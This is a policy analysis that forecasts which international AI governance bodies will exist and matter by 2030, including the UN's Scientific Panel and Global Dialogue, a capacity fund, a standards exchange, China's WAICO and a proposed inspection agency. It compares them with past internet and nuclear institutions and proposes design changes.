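The UN's two new AI bodies will probably still be working in 2030, but neither is likely to have produced a binding rule. A training network and China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will probably be operating too. A $3 billion capacity fund, a UN body that evaluates AI standards, and an agency with power to inspect AI developers seem much less likely.

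These forecasts are inferences from the past cases, not the findings of any source. There are too few cases to give exact odds, so the table lists outcomes that anyone can check at the end of 2030.

| Body | Closest past case | Likely by the end of 2030 | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Working Group on Internet Governance | Still reporting yearly; some regulators use its terms; no binding rule comes directly from it | No new members by the end of 2029, or a treaty in force that ties its limits to the Panel's findings |
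| Global Dialogue | Internet Governance Forum | Still meeting yearly; general texts and perhaps one modest technical agreement | Two years in a row without a meeting, or a Dialogue text that 50 governments have written into law |
| Capacity fund and network | Digital Solidarity Fund | A network that runs courses; less than $300 million paid into the fund | No courses, or $300 million or more paid in |
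| Standards exchange | The partnership on technology statistics that the ICT Task Force joined | A catalogue of standards, with no UN body grading them | UN evaluations of standards that regulators in ten countries rely on |
| WAICO | Dubai telecommunications treaty | Working in Shanghai, mostly on Chinese money; offers training but sets no limits on developers | No staff or programmes, or binding limits that members accept for their own developers |
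| Inspection or licensing agency | The 2005 proposals for a council to oversee ICANN | No agency with such powers in both the US and China | A treaty in force that lets outside inspectors check developers in both countries |

### The Scientific Panel

Like the Panel, the 2005 working group had members who served in a personal capacity, and governments had already scheduled a meeting to consider its report. The most durable part of that report was a definition. The Panel could have similar influence by explaining clearly what counts as an adequate safety test, because regulators could copy the explanation without negotiating anything.

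The working group had one subject and could propose a new institution, but the Panel covers seven domains and may not prescribe policy. Governments therefore have no proposals from it to adopt or reject, which makes the Panel less likely to be attacked but easier to ignore.

The Panel will probably survive, because its opponents lost the first vote on its members so heavily that they would have to change many votes to block the next group in 2029. A staff shortage is a bigger danger to the Panel than a hostile vote.

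The Panel would have more influence than forecast if governments began using its findings in their own tests. On 22 November 2026 it published a brief on capacity. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the brief highlights the value of countries testing AI in their own languages to find where it is unsafe. A health ministry could test one medical chatbot this way next year. If several ministries published such tests and credited the Panel, the forecast would look too low.

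### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue, like the Internet Governance Forum, is a yearly meeting that threatens nobody. Engineers and companies had a reason to defend the Forum because they feared that governments would take over the internet, but AI companies have no similar reason to defend the Dialogue.

The Dialogue's natural defenders are governments that have no place in other AI talks. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That claim is hard to verify, and Guterres has an interest in the figure, but it is close to the Advisory Body's count of 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major initiatives. These governments could cast more than half the votes in the General Assembly, though they probably couldn't give as much money as the Forum's donors do.

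A narrow agreement on shared terms or incident reports would make the Dialogue more useful than the forecast suggests. The Dialogue would matter less if governments held their serious negotiations elsewhere, and they may soon have to choose where to hold them. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, which he wants finished within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Dialogue's New York meeting in May 2027 will be important if governments discuss that framework there, but the Dialogue could become two days of speeches if they set up a separate group.

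Guterres leaves office about five weeks after making the call. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for global AI governance. The record supports the weaker claim that Secretaries-General have been good at starting digital bodies, but their support does not ensure that those bodies last. The Global Alliance faded even with a Secretary-General as its patron.

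### A fund and a network for AI capacity

Developing countries are the main supporters of Guterres's $3 billion fund and of the network of training centres. Governments have nominated centres for the network, but the fund was still a proposal when Guterres spoke in Bridgetown.

Participants there suggested another way to share costs. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would pay for regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The summit's closing statement urged the same groups to invest more, but Xinhua does not report any amounts.

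The fund shares the Digital Solidarity Fund's main weakness, which is that nobody has to pay. Its prospects are better in one respect, because today's potential donors are far richer and can give things other than cash. A company with spare computing power, for example, can donate some of it cheaply. But free computing time that expires after a year builds no lasting capacity unless someone has learned to use it.

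Donors can also run their own schemes and keep the credit. China's president has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight a year for each of the 134 countries in the developing countries' bloc at the UN. The number is small, but the ICT Task Force's one-off online course offered only about three places per country. A government that can earn this much goodwill from its own programme has little reason to put the money into a common fund.

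The network has better prospects because the centres already exist and mostly need coordination. It risks becoming a list of members, as the Global Alliance did. GeSCI's history suggests that the network should start with a few countries, a permanent staff and one job, such as teaching health officials to test AI systems before buying them.

One government or company could overturn the forecast for the fund by committing several hundred million dollars through a multi-year contract rather than a summit pledge.

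### An exchange for AI standards

Technical standards set out, for example, how to test an AI system or record where its training data came from. Governments declined to create the UN exchange that the Advisory Body wanted for registering and evaluating these standards. ITU and its partner organisations have since opened an online database of AI standards, which covers registration. The proposal to evaluate standards has little visible support from governments, and many standards organisations probably share Kerry's 2024 objection to it.

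The closest precedent is the modest UNCTAD-led partnership on technology statistics, in which each agency kept its own programmes and gained comparable numbers. But a standard can cost companies sales, unlike a statistic about phone ownership. If a regulator accepts one safety test and rejects another, companies that built their products around the rejected test have to pay for changes, so they would have good reason to resist a UN body that graded tests.

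This could change if regulators in large markets agreed to accept one another's test results. Developers would then save money by testing once, and they would want an authoritative list of accepted tests. Some of the exchange's opponents might then ask for it.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. It is unclear how members will vote, who will pay, and how many countries must ratify the agreement before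 it takes effect.

China Economic Review presents WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN, but Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, still proposes a framework centred on the UN and lists WAICO as a Chinese contribution.

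What sets WAICO apart is its combination of open membership and a focus on development, argue Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Writing shortly before the signing, they compared its planned design with 14 other AI bodies, agreements and laws. They scored the emphasis that each text places on seven groups of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and summarised the result in an index with five terms:

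orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue together scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body occupies WAICO's position. WAICO is less distinctive than they suggest, because by their own figures UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every country and scores +1. The scores are also based on stated aims. WAICO got the maximum for breadth of membership because any state may join, but its 29 founders make up only 15% of the UN's members.

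The nearest parallel to WAICO is the Dubai telecommunications treaty of 2012. China and Russia supported it, Brazil and many developing countries signed it, and the United States stayed out. WAICO could do more for its members than the treaty did, because it is a new organisation with a wealthy sponsor that can offer training places and open models, while the treaty only revised the rules of an existing agency.

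WAICO will also probably last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found a low death rate among young international organisations, which was a poor guide to UN panels but does apply to an organisation that states create directly. Survival would not make WAICO influential, though, and members that depend on Chinese money are unlikely to press China to limit its own developers.

WAICO would become much more important if China used it to put those developers under common safety rules. It would become much less important if China sharply cut its funding, unless other members were already paying a substantial share. In the meantime, countries do not have to choose between camps. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July and joined a mostly Western call for stronger control of AI in September.

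### An agency that could inspect or license AI developers

An inspection agency would check what AI developers are training, for instance by visiting data centres or examining records from their chips. Developers would need a licensing agency's permission to train or release a model.

Support for such an agency has grown since the Advisory Body decided against one in 2024, but mostly for milder versions. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers, asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The signatories come from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and from the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the text does not mention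 licensing. Guterres's proposed framework includes independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but governments have not begun talks on it.

The day after the call came out, Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That same week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN, compared with three in 2017, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports. A speech commits a government to little, so this count shows how far concern has spread but not what governments would accept.

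Advocates of international AI inspections look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because none of the UN's digital panels ever inspected anything. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. These works compare the two technologies because both have peaceful and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and rival powers have raced for the lead in both. Nuclear agreements also rely on scarce materials that inspectors can measure, uranium and plutonium, and advocates hope that advanced chips could play a similar part for AI.

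### What made the nuclear agency possible

The first attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. The US presented it in 1946, and it would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including Cold War tensions, secrecy and worries about sovereignty. One of the studies she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

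The IAEA, which began work in 1957, asked governments for less and offered them more. They kept their own nuclear programmes and could get help with civilian uses if they accepted checks that the help did not go into weapons. Inspections became widespread only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept them. According to the same study, that treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

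This history fits an AI agency badly in one important respect, which is who must accept inspections. The IAEA's compulsory inspections fall on countries without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency would have to start with the leading countries, because most advanced developers are American or Chinese. A close copy of the nuclear system could restrict every country except those with the most dangerous models.

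Hatz also summarises other differences that critics raise. AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies build much of it, and experts disagree about the risks. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, argued in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that verification is practically impossible because advanced work may be secret and the technology spreads quickly into many other systems.

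Kozyulin is probably right about policing every use of AI. Training the largest models is easier to monitor, since it takes huge numbers of chips, and the US and China have most of the known computing power. But inspectors would also have to find unknown chip clusters, and better methods could reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two things compared aren't closely alike, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it doesn't justify modeling an AI body on it.

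Among the digital cases, the agency most resembles the proposed councils to oversee ICANN. The US rejected those councils in 2005 because they required it to give up a power it already held. AI differs because the US could run the root zone file safely by itself, but it cannot protect itself from an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and China has the same problem with American laboratories. Each therefore has a reason to want checks on the other. The channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September is a very small step toward such checks.

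The forecast would change if both governments decided that a technical lead would not protect them, and if engineers could verify limits without exposing commercial or military secrets. Engineers can work on the second condition now. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that cooperating on complex technologies requires more trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information. She also notes that after 1945 governments briefly took seriously ideas that would normally seem extreme. If an AI disaster made governments similarly receptive, a tested verification method would be much more useful than another call for an agency.

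Buyers may be able to impose some checks sooner. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI models to be sold only if they can be cut off in an emergency. French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. According to allAfrica, he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported the call. Barbados alone has almost no bargaining power over a large AI company, but the EU has a good deal and would not need a General Assembly vote to set such conditions.

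### Design changes that the record supports

Governments should have a deadline for answering the Panel's main findings. Two earlier reports at least got a hearing because a summit was scheduled for 2005. The Panel could choose up to three findings a year, and governments could reply in writing before the next Dialogue, saying whether they accept each one and what they plan to do. The Assembly can't force them to answer, but the UN could publish a list of those that did. The serious risk is that governments would press the Panel's members to soften findings that would be awkward to answer. Letting only the members choose the findings would reduce that risk but not remove it. Many replies would also lack substance, but journalists and legislators could still quote them.

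Both bodies also need a small core staff with secure funding. The Forum's history suggests about six posts in the UN's regular budget, costing roughly $1 million a year, with donors paying for travel, translation and extra studies. The UN is cutting almost a fifth of its posts, so every new one would take money from something else, possibly from humanitarian work. Secure funding can also keep a useless body running. Governments could address both concerns by approving the posts for five years and then deciding again whether to fund them. If the regular budget can't cover the posts, five-year contracts with several donors would be the next best option.

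GeSCI and the cybercrime talks suggest that narrow tasks have a better record than broad ones. The best first task for the Dialogue is to write a common form for reporting AI incidents, and the best for the capacity network is to test AI used in health care locally. But a body might improve its reporting forms while the most dangerous systems went unchecked, and the Forum is a counterexample because it has lasted twenty years with a very broad subject. A narrow task can therefore help a body get a first result, but governments would still need somewhere else to discuss the largest risks.

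Finally, the Assembly should commit to deciding whether to continue each body, instead of saying that it "may" consider the question. Regular reviews seem to have helped the Forum. A compulsory vote in the session that opens in September 2027 would be somewhat risky, because the bodies would have little to show and the US would have another chance to campaign against them. A first vote in 2030 would be fairer. By then governments could use four or five annual reports to check which of their own rules, tests or training courses had changed because of the bodies' work.
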